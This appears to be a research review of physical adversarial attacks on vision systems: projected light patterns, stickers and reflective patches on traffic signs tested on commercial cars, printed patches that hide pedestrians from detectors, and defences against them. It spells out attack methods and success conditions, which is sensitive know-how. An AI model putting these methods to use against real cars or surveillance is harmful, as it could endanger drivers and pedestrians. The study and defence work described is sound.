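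Two other experiments used a projector for both kinds of pattern. Huang and Ling compared SPAA with a method that attacks a photograph digitally and then works out what to project to reproduce the result. Both methods spread a faint pattern over the scene instead of using a bounded patch. With image changes of roughly equal size, SPAA succeeded in 68% to 92% of targeted attacks on three classifiers, compared with 20% to 41% for the digital method. In untargeted attacks, SPAA always succeeded, and the digital method succeeded 85% of the time on one classifier and always on the other two. Accounting for the projector during optimisation therefore matters a lot when the goal is difficult, but the untargeted attacks were too easy to show much difference.

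Kusakabe and colleagues compared a pattern optimised in a computer simulation with one optimised in the physical scene, a 1:12 model of a room. The pattern optimised in simulation made half of a locker disappear from the depth estimate there, but had a much weaker effect when projected. The pattern optimised in the scene worked about as well when projected as the other had in simulation. This supports Biton and colleagues' explanation more directly than their own comparison does, but it is a single example.

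The attack also seems sensitive to small changes in viewpoint. The highest confidence for the car was 0.16 with one lens and 0.59 when the second was included, although the two lenses are in almost the same place. PAPLA photographs the scene from a fixed position, so there is no particular reason to expect its patterns to work from elsewhere.

In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) addressed this by reconstructing the scene in 3D and averaging the loss over 18 viewpoints, much as EOT does. They photographed the real projections from 20 new viewpoints in each of five scenes. Untargeted attacks succeeded in 74.9% of cases, compared with 58.3% for SPAA, which models a single viewpoint. Targeted attacks succeeded in 32.0% of cases, compared with 7.2% for SPAA, so it is still hard to make a projection that produces a chosen label from many angles.

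### Surface, light and distance

Biton and colleagues tested the effect of surface colour by projecting a patch onto each of six cups that differed only in colour, with Faster R-CNN as the detector. The table shows how much the patch lowered the detector's confidence, averaged over three runs.

| Cup | Reduction in confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| White, light grey, yellow | 100 |
| Green | 78.44 |
| Orange | 46.22 |
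| Blue | 44.76 |

The equation for g predicts this, since the projector can do little to change a colour that the surface barely reflects. But a pale cup also reflects more of the projector's total light, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the pattern.

To test the other factors, the researchers attacked YOLOv3's detection of the model car in all 81 combinations of three projectors, three levels of ambient light, three distances and three angles. They report the median reduction in confidence for each setting.

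| Factor | Settings | Median reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 lumens | 6.7, 9.2, 29.6 |
| Ambient light | 100, 200 and 400 lux | 12.7, 10.6, 8.9 |
| Distance | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0.65, 15.9, 76.5 |
| Camera angle | 0, −20 and 20 degrees | 45.5, 10.5, 6.3 |

The PAPLA paper concludes that its attack is robust to ambient light because the light's effect was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because the median fell with each increase in light and the very large differences between distances would make a moderate effect hard to detect. SLAP's results over a similar range of light also suggest that ambient light matters.

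Distance had by far the largest effect, but beyond 1.5 metres the detector did not find the car at all, even without a patch. At 1.5 metres the detector was therefore already close to failing, and a small disturbance might have been enough to make it miss the car. The main comparison used this distance for both the car and the stop sign. Not every disturbance worked there, since the stickers left confidence at 0.96 or higher with one lens. Plain projected light would have been a better control than the stickers because, like the projected patch, it would have brightened the object.

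At half a metre, by contrast, projection lowered confidence in the car by a median of only 0.65%, while the printed patch in the first experiment had lowered YOLOv3's confidence in it by 3% from the same distance. The projection figure includes results from weak projectors and oblique angles, and the patches may have differed in size. Even so, the results at this distance show no sign that optimising in the scene solved the problem Biton and colleagues set out to solve.

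They also tested PAPLA outdoors on a full-size parked car and a stop sign, using another detector, YOLOv4. By the last iteration, the detector's confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0 for the car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for the sign. These trials show the procedure can work outside a laboratory. But the scores fluctuated between iterations, so the final values depend partly on when the researchers stopped. They did not test stickers or plain light outdoors. PAPLA also needs a static object with a solid surface, because the projector cannot follow a moving target.

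### Searching for a colour instead of a pattern

An attacker can avoid most of these difficulties by projecting a single colour. *Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, Shi and Tian, 2022) describes the light by the corners of a polygon, its colour and its intensity. A four-cornered patch needs 12 numbers, compared with 1,875 for SLAP's grid. The attack chooses them by particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate settings moves towards the best ones found so far. The attack needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

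The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 97.6% of 1,000 digital images, on all 74 physical samples indoors, and on 92 of 112 (82.1%) outdoors. The physical tests used no position search because the light covered the whole object.

The digital result is weak evidence of how well projected light works. Hu and colleagues tried 27 colours, and even the least effective, a medium grey, succeeded on 77.8% of images, so the choice of colour added at most about 20 points. If the 27 were all the RGB combinations of 0, 127 and 255, as the ones they name suggest, they included black. Black must then have succeeded on at least 77.8% of images, although a projector showing black adds no light and could not fool a model. The simulation apparently blended each colour into the image, so it could darken the image, which a projector cannot do.

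## Altered traffic signs, from laboratory models to commercial cars

Many new cars recognise traffic signs and show them on the dashboard, so researchers can test printed attacks on finished products as well as on laboratory models. By 2017, stickers on a stop sign could fool laboratory classifiers in most video frames. In a later test on four commercial cars, the attacks failed completely in 28 of 30 combinations of attack and car function. Some cars keep a recognised sign in memory, which may explain part of the difference between the laboratory and commercial results.

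### Choosing where the stickers go

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used black and white stickers to make classifiers read a stop sign as a speed limit. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), adds a change δ to the image of the sign and chooses δ to minimise

λ · size(m ⊙ δ) + NPS + E[ J(f(x + T(m ⊙ δ)), t) ]

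Here m is the mask, NPS is a non-printability score, J is the loss for the target label t, and T warps the change to match the view of the sign. λ sets how strongly the method limits the size of the change. The average covers both real photographs of signs and simulated variations, because the researchers expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects.

They chose the stickers' positions as follows:

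1. Let the mask cover the whole sign, and measure the size of the change by the sum of its absolute values (the L1 norm).
2. Look at where the changes gather, and draw a new mask over those regions, shaped to resemble graffiti.
3. Optimise again inside the new mask, measuring size by the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm).

The L1 penalty produces large changes at the few most sensitive pixels, while an L2 penalty spreads smaller changes over all the pixels that help. Suppose the attacker needs a total effect of 1 on the target score, and a unit of change has an effect of 1.0 at pixel a and 0.8 at pixel b. Changing only a gives an L1 penalty of 1 and changing only b gives 1.25, so under L1 the optimiser changes only a. Under L2, the optimiser changes a by 0.61 and b by 0.49, which gives the smallest possible penalty, 0.78.

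This way of choosing the stickers' position is a heuristic, because the attacker never compares the loss for stickers in different places. The first optimisation shows where changes help when the whole sign can change, but a few solid stickers might work better elsewhere. A person also draws the final mask by eye. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected the attack, but they give no figures for the effect.

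### Laboratory and drive-by rates

They attacked two small classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which Lovisotto and colleagues later attacked with projected light. LISA-CNN recognises 17 common American signs and is 91% accurate on its test images. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and is 95.7% accurate.

The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 metres) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the drive-by test, the researchers filmed the sign with a phone from a car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 32 kilometres an hour. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen.

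| Attack on the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The paper does not give the number of frames, but a rate of 84.8% requires at least 33. The 87.5% comes from two recordings, so there were very few independent trials.

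The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it in the same way as in the images used for optimisation, which would not happen in a car. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%. The researchers did not test plain stickers of the same shape, but covering part of the sign probably doesn't explain the results, since it would rarely produce one particular wrong label.

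GTSRB-CNN is still used as a target. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places patches along the edges of signs and reports close to 80% success with full access to the model, using A4 prints much smaller than real signs.

### The first reported success on a commercial car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They had no access to the car's software, so they optimised their changes to speed-limit signs against classifiers they had trained themselves. The changes were in shades of grey, to look like wear or sun damage. They covered the whole face of the sign, so they were not patches in the narrow sense and there was no position to choose.

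The researchers expected few altered signs to transfer to the car, so they filtered the signs before printing. They showed about 1,500 on a television, photographed the screen from various distances and angles, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it recognised the unaltered version. The researchers picked some of these by hand and printed them at full size.

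They then drove one car around a closed track for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour and read the recognition system's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and did so on almost every lap. The paper does not report how many signs they printed or how many laps they drove.

The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had passed the filter. Even if all 100 or so had been printed, 40 successes would be less than 3% of the original 1,500, although some of the rejected signs might have worked too.

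Morgulis and colleagues counted a success when the car displayed the attacker's chosen speed limit or when the recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted no reaction as a failure, but it would be a success for an attack meant to hide signs, so the 40% success rate is not comparable with later results for hidden signs.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from four popular brands. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, for a total of five recognition functions.

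Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: a version of RP2 for object detectors, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). All three used stickers to hide a sign. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. They optimised each attack against two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign and 30 combinations of pattern and function. They drove past each sign three times at 8 kilometres an hour on the roof of a car park.

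The attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The driver needs to see a stop sign displayed before passing it, and a speed limit just as the car passes, since these cars only display a new limit then. All the cars displayed the clean signs every time.

| Function | Patterns that worked, out of 6 | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, first car | 0 | No |
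| Stop signs, second car | 2 | Yes |
| Speed limits, second car | 0 | Yes |
| Speed limits, third car | 0 | Yes |
| Speed limits, fourth car | 0 | Yes |

Two patterns, one from RP2 and one from SIB, hid the stop sign from the second car in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 2 out of 30, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had reportedly worked on a commercial car, but it failed in every combination here. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%.

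The paper does not report a test with unoptimised stickers. But four of the six patterns failed against the second car's stop-sign function. If all six covered similar areas, hiding part of the sign was not enough by itself to defeat the function.

Three runs per combination are very few. By the formula that Shrestha and colleagues used for their model vehicles, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never varied, but this formula does not require variation. The overall rate is more reliable. If the 30 combinations were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 22%, still far below 51.6%.

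The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they counted every car sold by five brands, including one that they did not test but listed to keep the others anonymous. They also assumed that all of a brand's models use the same system. They told the makers of all four cars about their results and agreed with the companies on this partial anonymity.

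### Cars that remember a sign's place

Wang and colleagues then investigated why so many attacks had failed. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for up to a minute. Then they drove past the sign's location. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

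If a car remembers signs it has detected, an attacker who wants to hide one has to make the detector miss it in every frame as the car approaches. Suppose that a camera records 20 frames of a stop sign, and that the attack works in each frame with a probability of 0.9, independently. The attack would then hide the sign on only about 12% of drives, since 0.9^20 is about 0.12.

An attack with a false sign succeeds if the detector accepts the sign in even one frame. If the detector has a 0.1 probability of accepting it in each frame, independently of the others, the probability of at least one acceptance in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88.

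Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones show the sign from almost the same distance and angle and in the same light. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames on average could therefore hide it in every frame of as many as 90% of drives, if all the failures fall in one drive out of ten. If the attack instead fails in the last two frames of every drive, it never hides the sign for a whole drive.

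An attack can fail at the same point in every drive because its success depends on distance. When Wang and colleagues tested RP2 on a detector they had full access to, it hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. A car that retains detections from one frame to the next would very likely recognise the sign before passing it.

Memory does not fully explain why the patterns failed on commercial cars. All six failed on the car without memory, and the function that two of them defeated is in a car with memory. Many of the patterns may not have transferred to the cars' models at any distance.

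### Scores for a whole approach

Few researchers can borrow several cars, so Wang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the success of a whole approach from ordinary per-frame rates. Let d be the distance over which the detector normally sees the sign, and divide it into n equal stretches with per-frame success rates f_1 to f_n. Let v be the car's speed and t the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. The car then has d/(vt) chances to memorise the sign. With k = d/(nvt) chances in each stretch, the scores are

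hiding a sign: product over i of f_i^k

showing a false sign: 1 − product over i of (1 − f_i)^k

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, an attacker hides a sign 3.1% of the time and gets a false sign accepted 96.9% of the time.

The next table shows how these scores change the results of earlier attacks, all of which used printed stop signs or false stop signs. "Same model" means the detector the researchers optimised the pattern for, and "other models" is an average over six different detectors.

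| Attack | Tested on | Average over frames (%) | Whole approach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | Same model | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| | Other models | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB, hiding | Same model | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| | Other models | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE, hiding | Same model | 47.5 | 5.2 |
| | Other models | 35.7 | 11.0 |
| SIB, false sign | Same model | 29.1 | 87.6 |
| | Other models | 31.7 | 64.2 |

SIB's per-frame average makes it look three times better at hiding a sign than at faking one on its own model, but faking is about twice as successful over the whole approach. Scoring the whole approach also changes which improvements look worthwhile. One refinement from the SIB paper raised the per-frame rate of a false sign from under 70% to over 80%, but the whole-approach score rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked nearly every time.

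Surprisingly, RP2 and FTE do better on other models than on their own by the new score. This is probably because the figure for other models is an average of six scores, so one detector that the pattern fools at every distance can raise it a lot.

The scores depend heavily on t, the time memorising takes, which nobody has measured precisely. The parked-car test shows only that one second is enough. At 48 kilometres an hour, the formula gives RP2 a score of about 15% on its own model if t is one second, and about 2% if t is half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. The formula also treats the chances as independent, so it has the same problem as the 20-frame calculation, though with fewer and longer steps.

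Speed also matters. In the tests on commercial cars, driving the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 48 kilometres an hour, it would take less than 4 seconds. By the researchers' formula, the slow approach gave the cars about six times as many chances to memorise the sign. A pattern that failed on the car park roof might therefore work better on a road, although a pattern that never fools the car's model would still fail.

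### False signs on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues' tests on actual cars covered only hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of false signs on two commercial systems. The researchers used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that a detector detects as signs. The cars displayed a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. After every run, the researchers moved the car away to clear its memory.

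This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but the two studies used different attacks and signs, so memory alone may not explain the difference. The pictures also kept some resemblance to real signs, since 21% of answers in a survey of 121 people identified Ma and colleagues' pictures as the real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign. But resemblance alone rarely fooled the detector. In simulation, removing the part of the objective that targets the detector cut the success rate for false stop signs from over 80% to 0.9%.

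A car may also recognise a false sign too late to act on it. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues' picture made the car stop in all ten runs. SIB's false sign never did, because the car recognised it only at short range.

### Reflective patches at night

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, hid speed limits from commercial cars with patches of reflective material. Each patch matches the colour of the sign around it by day, but at night it reflects the car's headlights straight back to the car and appears bright in the camera image. Because the patch is a single colour, it has no pattern within it to optimise, so the attacker uses a black-box search to choose the patches' positions and sizes.

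The researchers drove each of two commercial cars towards a speed-limit sign 20 times with the patches and 20 times without. One car recognised the clean sign in 19 runs and the altered one in 8, and the other recognised them in 18 and 5. The paper gives success rates of 60% and 75%, but these include runs in which the cars would have missed the sign anyway. Subtracting the misses on the clean sign leaves 55 and 65 percentage points. The researchers did not test the cars with reflective patches in random positions, so it is unclear how much the position search contributed.

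Tsuruoka and colleagues contrast their results with the 0% that Wang and colleagues found for speed limits. The comparison is loose because the cars and signs differed and the earlier tests took place in bright sunlight. But the reflective patches had an advantage against a car with a memory, because on a research detector they worked in every frame from 50 metres down to 15, whereas RP2's success rate varied widely with distance.

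The same researchers tested a defence that uses two polarising filters, one over the headlight and one over the camera. The patch reflects light without changing its polarisation, so the camera's filter blocks it, while the ordinary sign surface scatters the light and stays visible. The filters raised recognition of altered stop signs from 0% to 100% on two research systems. Recognition of altered speed limit signs rose from 0% to 100% on one system and to 75% on the other. Ordinary printed stickers scatter light much as the sign does, so the filters would probably not stop them.

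## Printed patches against pedestrian detectors, and defences tested on them

Stop signs have the same shape and colours, so an attacker can work out exactly where a sticker should go, but people differ in size, clothing and pose, and they move. In 2019, Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from a detector with a printed square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch at the centre of each box it returned, and used EOT and gradient steps to lower the highest objectness score. Because the detector supplies the boxes, the method needs no labelled images, and an attacker could use footage from the place they want to enter.

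They tested the printed patch by filming a person holding it, and did not report a success rate. The patch seemed to work well if the person held it in the right place, but patches made for YOLOv2 did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Later researchers have tried to improve transfer and to measure how well the patches work when printed.

### Attacking three parts of the detector

A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes for each person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the most confident box and deletes any others that overlap it too much. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that a patch which only lowers confidence leaves the other parts of the detector free to compensate. Their method, TriPatch, still uses gradient steps but minimises a weighted sum of three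 quantities:

- the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person";
- the overlap between those boxes and the real people, weighted by confidence;
- a penalty on overlaps among the most confident boxes.

For two boxes with confidences c₁ and c₂ and overlap o, the last penalty is

log(1 + e^(o − τ)) · c₁ · c₂

where τ is the overlap above which NMS deletes the weaker box, usually 0.5. Yan and colleagues explain that this term makes the boxes suppress each other, but it seems to do the opposite. Suppose both confidences are 0.8 and the overlap is 0.7. Cutting the overlap to 0.3 lowers the penalty from 0.51 to 0.38, but NMS then keeps both boxes instead of one. NMS never deletes the most confident box anyway, so it cannot make a person disappear. Lowering both confidences to 0.7 reduces the penalty almost as much, to 0.39, and this may be how the term helps.

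A further penalty keeps the patch smooth and its average brightness near mid-grey, to make it easier to print and photograph.

In digital tests on pedestrian photographs, patches made for each of eight detectors reduced that detector's average precision to between 0.9% (YOLOv2) and 28.4% (Faster R-CNN). With the method of Thys and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 5.7% and 39.4%. It is unclear how well the new patches transfer between detectors, because the labels in the paper's transfer table contradict its text. A patch made for YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with a precision of 1.2% according to the labels, but 44.3% according to the text. The higher figure is more plausible, since even a patch made for Faster R-CNN left it with 28.4%.

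In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. Yan and colleagues ran 180 trials, 20 at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (−30, 0 and 30 degrees). They give the success rates only in a chart, but say the patch was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera.

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 18 succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, so modest differences between angles or distances could be due to chance. The paper does not state how many volunteers took part, and repeated trials with the same person in the same place are not independent. It also describes no trials with an unoptimised print of the same size. The distances tested are very short for surveillance. A patch would have to be 1.6 metres wide to look as large from 10 metres as this one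 does from 1.5 metres.

### Undetected in front of an approaching car

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* counts any overlap between a box and the person as a failed attack, so its method is designed to lower overlap as well as confidence. For each box, it multiplies the objectness, the "person" score and the overlap with the largest person in the image, who is usually the closest to the car. It then lowers the highest of these products.

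The attack also adds a wide border to about half of the training images, so that people fill a small part of the picture, as they do in images from a car's camera. It uses other techniques from T-SEA, an earlier attack that randomly alters the detector and cuts pieces out of the patch during optimisation so that the pattern does not depend on one model's details.

Their success measure is strict about boxes but lenient about images, because an image counts as a success if the detector misses even one of the people in it. If an image contains five people and each has an independent 10% chance of going undetected, the attack has a 41% chance of success. Even a patch of random noise succeeded on 16% to 23% of images. On seven of the eight detectors, the noise patch scored higher on this measure than on the ordinary attack success rate.

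A patch optimised on YOLOv2 succeeded against YOLOv2 on 71% of images and against YOLOv4 on 31%. These rates were 55 and 13 percentage points higher than the noise patch's, so much of the apparent transfer to YOLOv4 did not depend on the optimised pattern.

In the driving test, one person stood still, facing the car and wearing an A4 print on their chest. The car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 kilometres an hour while a phone inside it filmed. The researchers measured the longest time the detector missed the person completely.

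| Patch | Longest undetected stretch |
|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 0.40 s |
| NAP, a natural-looking patch | 0.17 s |
| T-SEA | 0.30 s |
| New patch | 2.30 s |

The detector reliably found the person when a blank sheet of paper covered part of the chest, so the covering does not explain the result. But 2.3 seconds at this speed is only about 4.5 metres, and the detector lost the person in roughly the last 4 metres of the approach. A car that stores earlier detections, as some commercial cars do with traffic signs, would probably have registered the person by then. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 4.5 metres in a third of a second.

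The paper gives one duration per patch and does not say how many times each test was repeated. The test used one person on one road, so it shows that the patch can hide someone at close range but not how often this would happen. The differences between the three older patches are only a few frames.

### Size, rotation and light

*Breaking the Illusion* tested more conditions, but on a table-top scene of household objects and a picture of a person. The researchers attacked each of these separately with small printed patches. The table shows YOLOv5's confidence score for the person, which was 0.70 without a patch. The patch was 7 centimetres wide unless the table gives another width.

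| What changed | Settings | Confidence in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Patch width | 4, 7, 11 cm | 0.68, 0.17, 0 |
| Turning the patch away from the camera | −60, −30, 0, 30, 60 degrees | 0.61, 0.46, 0.19, 0.38, 0.60 |
| Rotating the patch in its own plane | −60, −30, 0, 30, 60 degrees | 0.60, 0.52, 0.19, 0.50, 0.49 |
| Room light | 4, 10, 15, 61 lux | 0.63, 0.40, 0.16, 0.01 |
| Hue of a coloured lamp | 50, 132, 223, 305 degrees | 0.25, 0.29, 0.45, 0.62 |

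Rotating the patch by 30 degrees in either direction removed more than half of its effect. More light strengthened the patch on the person but weakened the one on a tennis racket, where YOLOv5's confidence rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.75 at 50 lux. A result at one light level is therefore weak evidence for other light levels or objects.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the physical results in software, using a second patch meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene. The trends matched for size and rotation, although the patch was stronger in software. Position and light were harder to imitate. A digital copy of the patch worked better than the printed one in the same position. A simple software imitation of the printed patch worked about as well as the digital copy, so it didn't capture whatever weakened the print in the room. The printed patch also stopped working when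 bright light overexposed the image, while the digital patch worked at every brightness the researchers simulated.

To simulate coloured light, they trained a small neural network to find the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best reproduced the lamp's effect. YOLOv3's average precision was 0.40 with the lamp on and 0.14 with the matching software changes, about 64% lower, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the patch's effect. The network learned from only 23 photographs and could only adjust the whole image at once. A real lamp changes each surface differently, and a simulation that modelled this might come closer.

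### Patterns built from colour clusters

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* builds the patch's pattern from larger blocks of colour because they remain visible at a distance, where fine detail blurs into a flat colour.

At every optimisation step, a standard algorithm groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour, and gives each pixel the average colour of its group. The attacker then applies EOT and runs the detector as usual. To update the original pixels, the attacker needs a gradient through the grouping step. For a cluster of n pixels, each pixel receives

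(1/n) · (sum of the gradients for all n pixels in the cluster)

If four pixels in a cluster have gradients of 4, −1, 2 and −1, each receives the average, 1. Their colours therefore change together, and the averaging cancels any advantage from fine detail within the cluster. This calculation assumes that a small colour change won't move any pixel to another cluster, so the gradient doesn't indicate where the cluster boundaries should go. The boundaries move only when the algorithm regroups the changed colours at the next step.

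In digital tests on YOLOv2, two cluster patches reduced average precision to 16.3% and 22.2%, compared with 25.0% for the patch of Thys and colleagues and 92.2% for random noise. Clustering a patch only after optimising it gave 30.6%, so the clusters need to be part of the optimisation. The comparison may favour the cluster patches somewhat, because the researchers tried up to 216 combinations of settings before presenting these two.

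The physical comparison used a screen to show each patch in front of six life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. The camera filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, with a black screen and random noise as controls. This set-up keeps the pose, position and lighting the same for every patch, which is nearly impossible with real people and printed patches. The cluster patches lowered the detector's score more than the older patch at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but with large, irregular jumps.

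These results support the method but not its explanation. The cluster patches were already stronger in software, so their advantage on the screen may not come from resistance to changes of scale. The test also didn't use printed patches. In a few trials with real people, both kinds of patch failed under most rotations and shifts, and they transferred too weakly to other detectors in physical tests for the researchers to report the results.

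### One fixed patch in a reconstructed scene

The cut-outs make physical tests easier to repeat, while *AdvScene* moves most of the testing into a computer. Yuan and Zhang photograph a real scene from many sides and reconstruct it as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs (a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting). They then add a patch that an attacker has optimised for one view:

1. Recolour the blobs on the object's surface that lie under the patch.
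2. Add new, smaller blobs there to reproduce the fine detail of the pattern.
3. Adjust both sets until the patch looks right from the original view, while keeping the new blobs on the surface and the rest of the scene unchanged from other views.

The reconstruction lets the computer show the same patch from any camera position. For the printed patches on seven real objects, it predicted a success rate of 46.0%, close to the measured 45.3%. The paper describes this as 99.3% consistency, but that is an average, and the errors were larger at a distance.

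| Distance and angle | Photographs (%) | Reconstruction (%) | Flat patch pasted in software (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, over 45 degrees | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15 degrees | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| Over 3 m, under 15 degrees | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m, 15 to 45 degrees | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |

The reconstruction matched the photographs clearly better than a pasted flat patch at close range, especially from the side. Beyond 3 metres, the flat patch was the better match. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

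They then placed patches in 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, and rendered 2,457 views of each. Targeted attacks worked best near the view the attacker had optimised the patch for, and weakened quickly as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the effect was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Larger patches worked in more views but still failed from oblique angles.

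None of these scenes included a patch on a person. The method assumes a mostly static scene and a rigid surface, so a walking pedestrian in loose clothing would be a much harder case. A car also needs to detect pedestrians from well beyond 3 metres, where the reconstruction was least accurate.

### Finding and removing the patch

A defender can leave the detector unchanged and clean each image first, instead of using adversarial training. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Nearly all of these defences look for the patch and remove or neutralise it. The researchers made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and pasted them onto photographs of people, producing 94,000 images.

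The table shows average precision for people, first as the mean over 11 detectors and then as the worst result. Without a defence, the mean was 30.7%. The last column describes digital attacks that Zheng and colleagues adapted to each defence, with full knowledge of how the defence works.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean (%) | Worst (%) | Against adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | A generative model marks regions unlike clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
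| PAD | A large segmentation model finds regions that do not belong with their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | A second detector looks for patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | More vulnerable than PAD |
| LGS | Smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply | 71.6 | 29.6 | Vulnerable to smoother patches |
| SAC | A segmentation network outlines patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
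| Jedi | Looks for areas with unusually irregular detail | 58.9 | 19.0 | Fairly robust |
| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | Fairly robust |
| DIFFender | A diffusion model, which includes randomness, finds unusual regions | 56.2 | 12.0 | Fairly robust |

NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detector best, with the lowest attack success rate. Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender held up fairly well when the attacker adapted to them, but they had given less protection to begin with. Only PAD was both strong in the ordinary test and largely unaffected by adapted attacks, but it took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

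Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Neither is strong evidence of robustness, because an attacker can approximate the gradient or search without one, as the black-box attacks on classifiers did. The case for Jedi and Zmask is stronger because they look for properties that seem to make patches work, so a patch that suppresses those properties to escape detection also loses some of its effect.

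The benchmark also found that defences helped little against patches that look like ordinary pictures. No defence raised precision by more than about 13 percentage points against either of two such attacks, compared with up to 43 points against other patches. But the natural-looking patches were weak attacks, leaving precision at 71% to 73% even without a defence, so the defences had much less lost precision to recover.

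How well a trained defence works also depends on which patches were in its training data. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's images raised its precision from 4.2% to 71.3% against one type of patch that was absent from the training data. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% on the same patches.

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker also offer guarantees for patches of limited size and number. Against a single patch, YOLOv3's precision was 68.5% with DetectorGuard, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet, which offers no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to it.

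### Defences in front of a camera

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone, at different distances, angles and light levels. They report that average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, although the shortest distance they list is 3 metres. The attacks also weakened in brighter light. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch directly, with precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

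LGS and NAPGuard largely removed the printed patches. PAD found them too, but it often mistook people for patches and masked them, so the detector missed those people. This error fits PAD's method, which looks for regions that stand out from the background, as a person can.

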